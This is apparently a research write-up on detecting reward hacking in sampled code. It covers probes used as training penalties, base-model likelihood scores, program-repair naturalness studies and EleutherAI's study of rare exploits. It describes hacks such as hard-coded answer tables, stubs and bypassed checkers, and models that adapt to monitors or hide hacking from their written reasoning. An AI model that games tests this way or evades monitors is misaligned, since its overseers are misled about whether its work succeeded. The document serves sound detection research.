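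The monitors' training data may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues trained their probes on labelled hacks from the same generator and the same kind of task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe in a similar way, it suppressed hacking much better, though in new training runs the model still showed signs of adapting to the probe.

Penalising a model for its written reasoning can also make hacking harder to detect from that reasoning without stopping it. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that this could happen.

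A monitor used as a training penalty is therefore a poor test of whether the penalty worked. Jiang and colleagues trained one model against a simple detector based on the words in the program. By step 240, hacks had returned and made up 46% of the passing programs in training, and the detector gave nearly all of them low scores. An activation probe not used in this training flagged 96% of the hacks.

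## Scoring the code by its likelihood under the base model

A base model can score every program in a batch without labelled hacks or instructions about what to look for. If hacks are odd code that turns up only in very large samples, a model of human code should give them low probabilities, so they should rank near the bottom of the batch. There is little evidence that this works. In program repair, models assign correct patches a slightly higher likelihood on average than wrong patches that pass the tests, but the difference is too small to sort individual patches reliably. The repair studies also don't separate hacks from ordinary bugs.

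### Computing the score

The natural model to score with is the base model that the generator was trained from. The generator itself is a worse choice because training on test results may have raised the probability it assigns to hacks. The prompt should contain the task description and the opening of the function, laid out as in a source file, but not the tests. It should be the same for every program for the task.

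The scoring model runs once over each program to compute $\log p(x \mid d)$, the total log-probability defined at the start. It should use a temperature of 1 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens, whatever settings the generator used, because a cut-off would give many real programs a probability of zero. Removing comments and running an automatic formatter first keeps the score from mostly measuring layout. The score is in nats (natural-log units) and can be reported as a total or as an average per token.

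Scores can be compared only between programs for the same task. A correct program for a hard task may have a total of −200, while a hack for an easy one has −20. Similarly, in *Attention*, a study of how to check patches, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ranked patches by likelihood only against others for the same bug, because the score depends on the code around the patch.

### Length, copied values and trained generators

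Total likelihood favours short programs, while average likelihood per token favours long programs with predictable stretches. In the invented example below, the correct program is an ordinary 120-token solution, and the lookup table stores ten eight-digit answers.

| Program | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a constant | 8 | −12 | −1.50 |
| Correct | 120 | −48 | −0.40 |
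| Table of answers, scored without the tests in the prompt | 200 | −244 | −1.22 |
| Same table, scored with the tests in the prompt | 200 | −60 | −0.30 |

Neither total nor average log-likelihood ranks the programs by how well they work. The constant program ranks as the most natural by total and the least natural by average.

The last two rows show what happens when the prompt contains the tests. If each digit is a separate token and the model cannot predict the answers, each digit adds about $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats to the negative log-likelihood, and the 80 digits add 184. With the answers in its prompt, the model can predict the copied digits almost perfectly, so almost all of the 184 nats disappear. The lookup table then has a better average score than the correct program.

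This distortion can also serve as a check. Someone could score each program with and without the tests in the prompt and take the difference,

$$\log p(x \mid d, \text{tests}) - \log p(x \mid d).$$

The difference would be about 184 nats for the table and close to zero for a program that takes nothing from the tests. It would also be small for a hack that stores only a few short answers, such as 0 or YES. For plain copying, a script that searches for values shared by the code and the tests works as well and takes less computation.

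Further training of the generator also makes the scores harder to interpret. If the generator has learned to write long variable names and careful error handling, the base model will give low total scores to all its programs, whether hacked or correct. The scores still allow comparisons within the batch, but a low score relative to human code no longer suggests a hack.

Subtracting the base model's log-probability for a program from the generator's may help, because the difference shows how much more likely training has made that program. In the idealised reinforcement learning described earlier, training on one task multiplies the probability of every passing program for that task by the same factor, so the difference would be equal for all of them. If one passing program has a much larger difference than the rest, training has favoured it for some other reason. That reason might be a trick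 that earned rewards on other tasks, but it might also be a preferred coding style.

The difference is hard to compute for a model that reasons before it writes code, because the probability of the code depends on the reasoning. The true likelihood is an average over every chain of thought the model might have produced.

### What filtering and selection do to likelihood

A pass/fail filter removes the failing programs and leaves the relative likelihoods of the others unchanged. If $Z$ is the probability that a candidate passes, a passing program $x$ has probability

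$$p(x \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(x)}{Z}$$

among the programs that remain. On the hard task used as an example earlier, correct programs and hacks together make up 0.0011 of the candidates, so $Z = 0.0011$ and $\ln Z = -6.8$. Two passing programs with log-probabilities of −60 and −75 move up to about −53.2 and −68.2. The gap is still 15, which means that the first is about 3.3 million times as likely as the second, just as it was before filtering.

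Picking a passing program at random therefore already selects programs in proportion to their likelihood. The hacks in the batch are mostly the kinds that the generator was most likely to write.

Best-of-$n$ can favour some passing programs over others, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a candidate has some property with probability $p$, for example that it is a hack. Best-of-$n$ can return such a program only if at least one of the $n$ candidates has the property, so

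$$P(\text{returned program has the property}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

If one candidate in a billion crashes the test machine, best-of-10,000 returns such a program at most once in 100,000 runs, however highly it scores. Similarly, it returns a program from the millionth of the generator's own samples with the lowest likelihoods at most 1% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the overall change. It is the average, over the returned programs, of the log of how much more likely selection has made them. To compute it for best-of-$n$, let $u$ be the share of the generator's output that scores below the returned program. Without selection, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ independent scores has density $nu^{n-1}$ instead, so

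$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ this is 8.2 nats. The calculation assumes that no two scores are equal. When programs tie and the system chooses among them at random, the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound.

#### Why a small divergence can still mean a hack

A divergence of 8.2 nats is enough to move all of the probability onto programs that the generator writes only once in about 3,700 attempts, even though it is small compared with the programs' total log-probabilities of around −60. If those programs are hacks and always score highest, best-of-10,000 returns a hack 93% of the time.

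The pass/fail filter on the hard task is another example. Its divergence is exactly $-\ln Z$, or 6.8 nats, but 91% of the programs it keeps are hacks. The divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the generator's usual distribution, and doesn't depend on whether the favoured programs are useful.

Nor does a rare hack have to be an unlikely piece of text. If hacks make up a share $h$ of the candidates, the log-probability of one particular hack is

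$$\log p(x) = \ln h + \log p(x \mid \text{hack}).$$

Suppose hacks occur once in 10,000 candidates, so that $\ln h = -9.2$, and that this hack is a short stub, which subtracts another 10 nats, for a total of −19.2. A correct program on an easy task may belong to a group that makes up 30% of candidates, which subtracts only 1.2 nats, but its names, loops and order of steps could easily subtract another 60, for a total of −61.2. The likelihood score therefore ranks the hack far above the correct program, even though the hack's group is 3,000 times rarer.

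For longer hacks, ordinary differences in wording can obscure the 9.2 nats, since a few unusual variable names could lower the log-likelihood by as much. A score based only on a program's most surprising tokens would dilute the signal less, but unusual names would also affect it.

Both limits, $np$ and the KL formula, are relative to the model that wrote the candidates. If reinforcement learning has raised that model's hacking rate to one in ten, $np$ exceeds 1 with more than ten candidates and is no longer a useful limit. Both limits also hold only for independent draws from a single prompt, so they don't cover a search that feeds earlier results back to the generator.

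### Evidence from program repair

Automated program repair offers the closest evidence on whether likelihood distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones when both pass the tests. Repair tools generate many candidate patches for a known bug and keep those that pass the project's tests. Researchers have labelled many of these surviving patches for correctness by hand. They call the negative log-probability of code its *entropy* and describe low-entropy code as *natural*.

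*Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Xia, Wei and Zhang, 2022) compared nine models with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote 200 patches per bug in each of up to three repair set-ups, at a temperature of 0.8, and the entropy of each patch was calculated from that model's own probabilities. The bugs came from two collections, Defects4J (real Java projects) and QuixBugs (short classic algorithms). Across 32 comparisons between correct patches and patches that passed the tests, correct patches had lower average entropy in 26, the same in three and higher in three.

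The differences were small. When Codex, an early OpenAI code model, rewrote single lines in Defects4J, entropy averaged 0.19 nats per token for correct patches, 0.28 for passing ones and 0.57 for failing ones. For a line of 15 tokens, the totals are about 2.9, 4.2 and 8.6 nats. Entropy therefore mostly separates passing patches from failing ones, which the tests already do. The passing group seems to include the correct patches, since Xia and colleagues define correct patches as a subset of passing ones. If so, the gap between correct patches and wrong ones that pass is somewhat larger than the 0.09 nats per token between the two averages.

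Xia and colleagues also found that checking patches in order of entropy turned up correct ones sooner than checking them in random order, but this ranking included the failing patches too. Total entropy worked slightly better than the average per token, and they suspect this is because the total favours short patches. That preference is sensible in repair, where a small edit to working code is often right, but for whole programs it would favour constants and stubs.

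#### Ranking patches that pass

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on passing patches only. They ran PraPR, a repair tool that tries every edit in a fixed set of templates, and labelled the 1,988 patches that passed, of which 83 were correct. For each bug with both correct and wrong patches, they used the language model CodeT5-large to rank the patches. These bugs had an average of 9.64 patches each, and the first correct patch came at an average position of 4.08 when ranked by total entropy and 4.67 when ranked by entropy per token.

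Ranking patches by entropy seems to have done only a little better than chance. A random order would put the first correct patch at an average rank of about 5.3 if each bug had one correct patch, and earlier if some had more. The paper stresses that entropy beats three older methods, which compare the patch with the buggy code, but those methods seem to have done worse than chance, with average ranks of 6.26 to 7.15.

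Scoring text can also give different scores to programs that behave the same way. One example from the study is that PraPR sometimes "fixes" a bug by replacing a condition with `false`, so that a block of code never runs. Deleting the block would have the same effect, but the older methods scored the two versions very differently. Likelihood also depends on wording, so it could easily have the same problem.

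Entropy did better in Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*. They subtracted the entropy of the patched code from that of the original and called the result *entropy-delta*. A positive value means the patch made the code more natural. For one bug in a charting library, the right fix, which checks that an object exists before using it, had an entropy-delta of 0.25, while a wrong patch that passed all the tests had −1.18.

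On a set of 197 bugs with 1,290 passing patches, one of them correct for each bug, entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs (64%). Shibboleth, an earlier ranking tool, ranked it first for 85. This is good evidence that likelihood can help distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones that also pass the tests.

They also used entropy-delta to classify 2,147 passing patches, accepting those with a positive value. It accepted 76% of the correct patches and rejected 62% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted patches, 90% were correct, but these figures imply that about 82% of all the patches were correct to begin with. At the same error rates, only 27% of accepted patches would be correct in the set of 1,290 used for ranking, where 15% of all patches are correct, and only 8% in the PraPR dataset, where 4% are correct.

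Memorization may also explain some of the success. The bugs in Defects4J and the developers' fixes are public, and a model trained on a fix will give it a high likelihood. Xia and colleagues checked 128 fixes generated by models with known training data and found that, for 20 of them, the developer's fix was in that data.

#### The 2026 critique

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests used unrealistic mixtures of patches. Some researchers had combined the output of tools run under different time limits, and some had added human patches to raise the number of correct ones. Williams and colleagues used two datasets in which every patch came from tools run under the same conditions. One contains 819 patches, 129 of them correct, from ten traditional tools. The other contains 170 patches, 63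 of them correct, from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model.

Williams and colleagues tested six detectors, including one based on naturalness. On the traditional patches, this detector accepted 54% of the correct patches and 51% of the wrong ones, so it barely separated them. On the RepairLLaMA patches, it accepted 79% of the correct ones and 77% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the detector accepts too many patches from language models because these tend to look more natural than traditional ones.

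This second result matters more for sampled programs, because a language model wrote every candidate. A traditional tool can insert code that no model would write, which a likelihood score may detect, but a wrong program that a model wrote and that passed the tests probably has few such oddities left to detect.

The other detectors were not much better in practice. Williams and colleagues counted how many patches a developer would have to inspect before finding a correct one, and random selection beat the detectors in 71–96% of cases, depending on the detector. A bug often has only a few patches, so ranking them can't help much. In an earlier experiment they cite, the median was two different patches per tool and bug. Ranking could help more in a batch with thousands of passing programs.

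The critique applies most strongly to using naturalness to accept or reject patches. Entropy may still rank the patches for one bug better than chance, as the two earlier studies found. Sampled programs are closer to the ranking case because they usually have no original version to compute an entropy-delta against, and so no obvious cut-off.

Yang, Kolak and colleagues caution that language models learn from code that contains bugs and score code one token at a time. A subtly wrong program spread over several readable lines may therefore get a better score per token than a correct but dense one-line solution.

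### EleutherAI's study of rare exploits

The repair studies cover all kinds of wrong patches. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used likelihood to study hacks specifically. It wanted to predict during training whether a model would learn to hack, while hacks were still too rare to observe directly.

The testbed, called djinn, contains 1,200 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own checker, which is vulnerable to that exploit but not to the others. For example, one checker skips all its tests if the code contains a certain phrase, and another leaves the expected output where the program can read it. Each problem includes a hint that makes it possible to work out the exploit. A second, secure checker shows whether a program that passed the vulnerable one solves the problem.

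EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on examples of 14 exploit types and tested it on 10 others, leaving out two types because the problems for them were low quality. The probabilities in the study come from this model at successive stages of training, not from a base model.

#### Estimating the chance of a rare hack

If a model hacks once in a billion attempts, ordinary sampling will almost never show it. EleutherAI therefore used *importance sampling*, which draws from a different source that produces hacks more often and then corrects for the difference. It gave the model the first few words of a chain of reasoning, $y$, and let the model complete the reasoning and the code. The estimated probability of a hack on one problem is

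$$\hat p(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ produced a hack and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would have begun its reasoning this way by itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability of this opening under the source that supplied it. If an opening has a probability of one in a billion under the model and one in 1,000 under the source, a hack that follows it counts as one millionth of a hack.

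The openings must lead to hacks and be fairly likely under the model. EleutherAI got them from a *donor*, a copy of GPT-OSS-20b fine-tuned to answer problems with exploits and no reasoning. When allowed to reason, the donor still produced an exploit about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually mentioned the planned exploit. Because the fine-tuning had not trained the reasoning directly, these openings stayed close to what the original model might write.

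At the first stage of training, five-word openings from the donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits 0.5% of the time. The more likely openings led to exploits more often, so a high likelihood was not a sign of honest reasoning.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with how often the model hacked when it was given no opening. For most stages, it measured this rate from 64 attempts per problem.

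| Training stage | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to stage 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They became roughly right only once hacks were common enough to count directly. The values above 1 are impossible as probabilities and show how noisy the method is. Most of the early estimates depended on between one and ten successful hacks, and a single opening with an unusually large weight could make up most of the sum.

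The method is correct on average if the source covers every opening the model might use. In practice the source misses the openings that most often lead to hacks, so the estimate leaves those hacks out. EleutherAI concludes that a low estimate isn't enough to certify a training run as safe. The same caution applies to a batch of sampled programs, because the likelihood of the hacks someone has thought of is only a lower limit on the likelihood of all hacks.

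#### Early hacks looked accidental

To find what the openings had missed, EleutherAI took the cases where the model had hacked without help and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Training stage | Hacks examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
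| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early hacks followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything. The model seemed to be working on the problem and happened to write code that the checker wrongly accepted. Deliberate hacks became common only with more training. The supplied openings suggested an exploit from the start, so they didn't reproduce how most early hacks arose.

If this holds more widely, the rare hacks found in large samples from a model without such training may mostly come from ordinary attempts to solve the problem. A monitor that reads reasoning would then find little, and the code might look ordinary to the base model as well. But the evidence is thin, because there were only four hacks at stage 6. Searching for a few words also misses a model that plans an exploit in neutral terms, for example by noting that the checker accepts a certain error code.

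The labels may also be unreliable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier post about the same testbed, reports that many apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that passed a weak checker, although later versions of the dataset contained fewer of them. In the 2026 study, EleutherAI excluded two exploit types from its main analyses because they often resulted from poor code. One was hard-coding, the type most relevant to a batch filtered by unit tests.

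#### Predicting which hacks would emerge

The estimates were far too low, but their trend was informative. EleutherAI used the first few training stages to predict whether the hacking rate for each exploit type would ever exceed 10%. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen type that exceeded 10% gets a higher score than a randomly chosen type that didn't. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

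| Predictor | AUC, earlier cut-off | AUC, later cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, openings from the donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, openings from a donor of another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last row is a plain likelihood score. EleutherAI placed an example exploit directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between, and tracked how its log-probability changed during training. This score was no better than guessing.

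The experiment tested whether the predictor could forecast if a type of exploit would become common later in training. It didn't compare hacked programs with correct ones, so it doesn't show that likelihood can't identify hacks. Leaving out the reasoning probably also made the forecasts worse, because GPT-OSS-20b normally reasons before it writes code.

The perfect score for the donor's openings is also weaker evidence than it looks. There were only 16 cases, six positive and ten negative, and eight of the negatives came from a control model trained on unrelated data. As EleutherAI acknowledges, the task was therefore mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not.

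### A direct comparison

None of these studies uses a base model to score both hacked and correct programs that pass the tests for the same task. The experiment would be fairly simple with an open base model. One would sample many programs per task, keep those that pass, label them by reading the code, and compute the AUC within each task for both total and average log-probability. Scoring programs with ordinary bugs separately would show whether likelihood detects hacks in particular or just wrong programs.

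Finding enough programs is the main difficulty. With 20 hacks and 20 correct programs, an uninformative score could produce an AUC anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68 by chance. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. In the earlier example of a hard task, where one candidate in 10,000 is correct, finding 100 correct programs would take about a million candidates. Pooling the within-task comparisons from many tasks would be more practical.

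The total log-likelihood also favors short programs. If the hacks are mostly short stubs, they will rank as more likely than the correct programs, and someone could mistake this effect of length for a finding about hacks. Comparing programs of similar length would remove most of the effect, but it would also leave out the shortest hacks.

### Selecting less strictly, or for familiarity

Likelihood can also influence which program a system returns. One option is *softened* best-of-$n$, which chooses candidate $i$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\beta}$, where $s_i$ is the candidate's score. A larger $\beta$ gives lower-scoring candidates a better chance. The output stays closer to the generator's own distribution than it would if the system always took the highest-scoring candidate.

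With pass/fail tests, softened selection doesn't change the share of hacks among the passing programs, because they all have the same score and so the same weight. It helps only with graded scores. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the speed-up, and 1,000 candidates include 300 correct programs that are twice as fast as the baseline and one hack that appears to be 1,000 times as fast. Ordinary best-of-$n$ always returns the hack. Among these 301 programs, softened selection picks the hack 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 7% with $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 2$, however, a correct program that is twice as fast as another is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen, so much of the benefit of measuring speed is lost.

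Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a similar criticism of a 2025 method that keeps the selected answers close to the model's usual output. It prevents large losses, but it also passes over better answers that are slightly unusual. They propose a penalty on each unfamiliar answer instead, which they call caution. The selected answer is the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

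where $\hat r$ is the score from a reward model, $T$ is the reward model's internal representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $P_\theta$ is a small network trained to predict that representation on typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those in its training data, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. Training it requires sample answers but no labels.

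Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the novelty network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
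|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The way familiarity was measured also mattered. When the network learned to predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers never rose above 74.9%.

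The penalty partly measured format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

Penalizing unfamiliar answers avoids many of a reward model's mistakes, because its scores become unreliable for answers unlike its training examples. Unit tests fail differently, because they pass any wrong program that produces the expected outputs, however familiar its code is. A stub that returns 0 is very common code, so a penalty on code that is unlikely under the base model would probably leave it near the top of the ranking. On a hard task, the same penalty could lower the rank of the only correct program if that program uses an unusual method.
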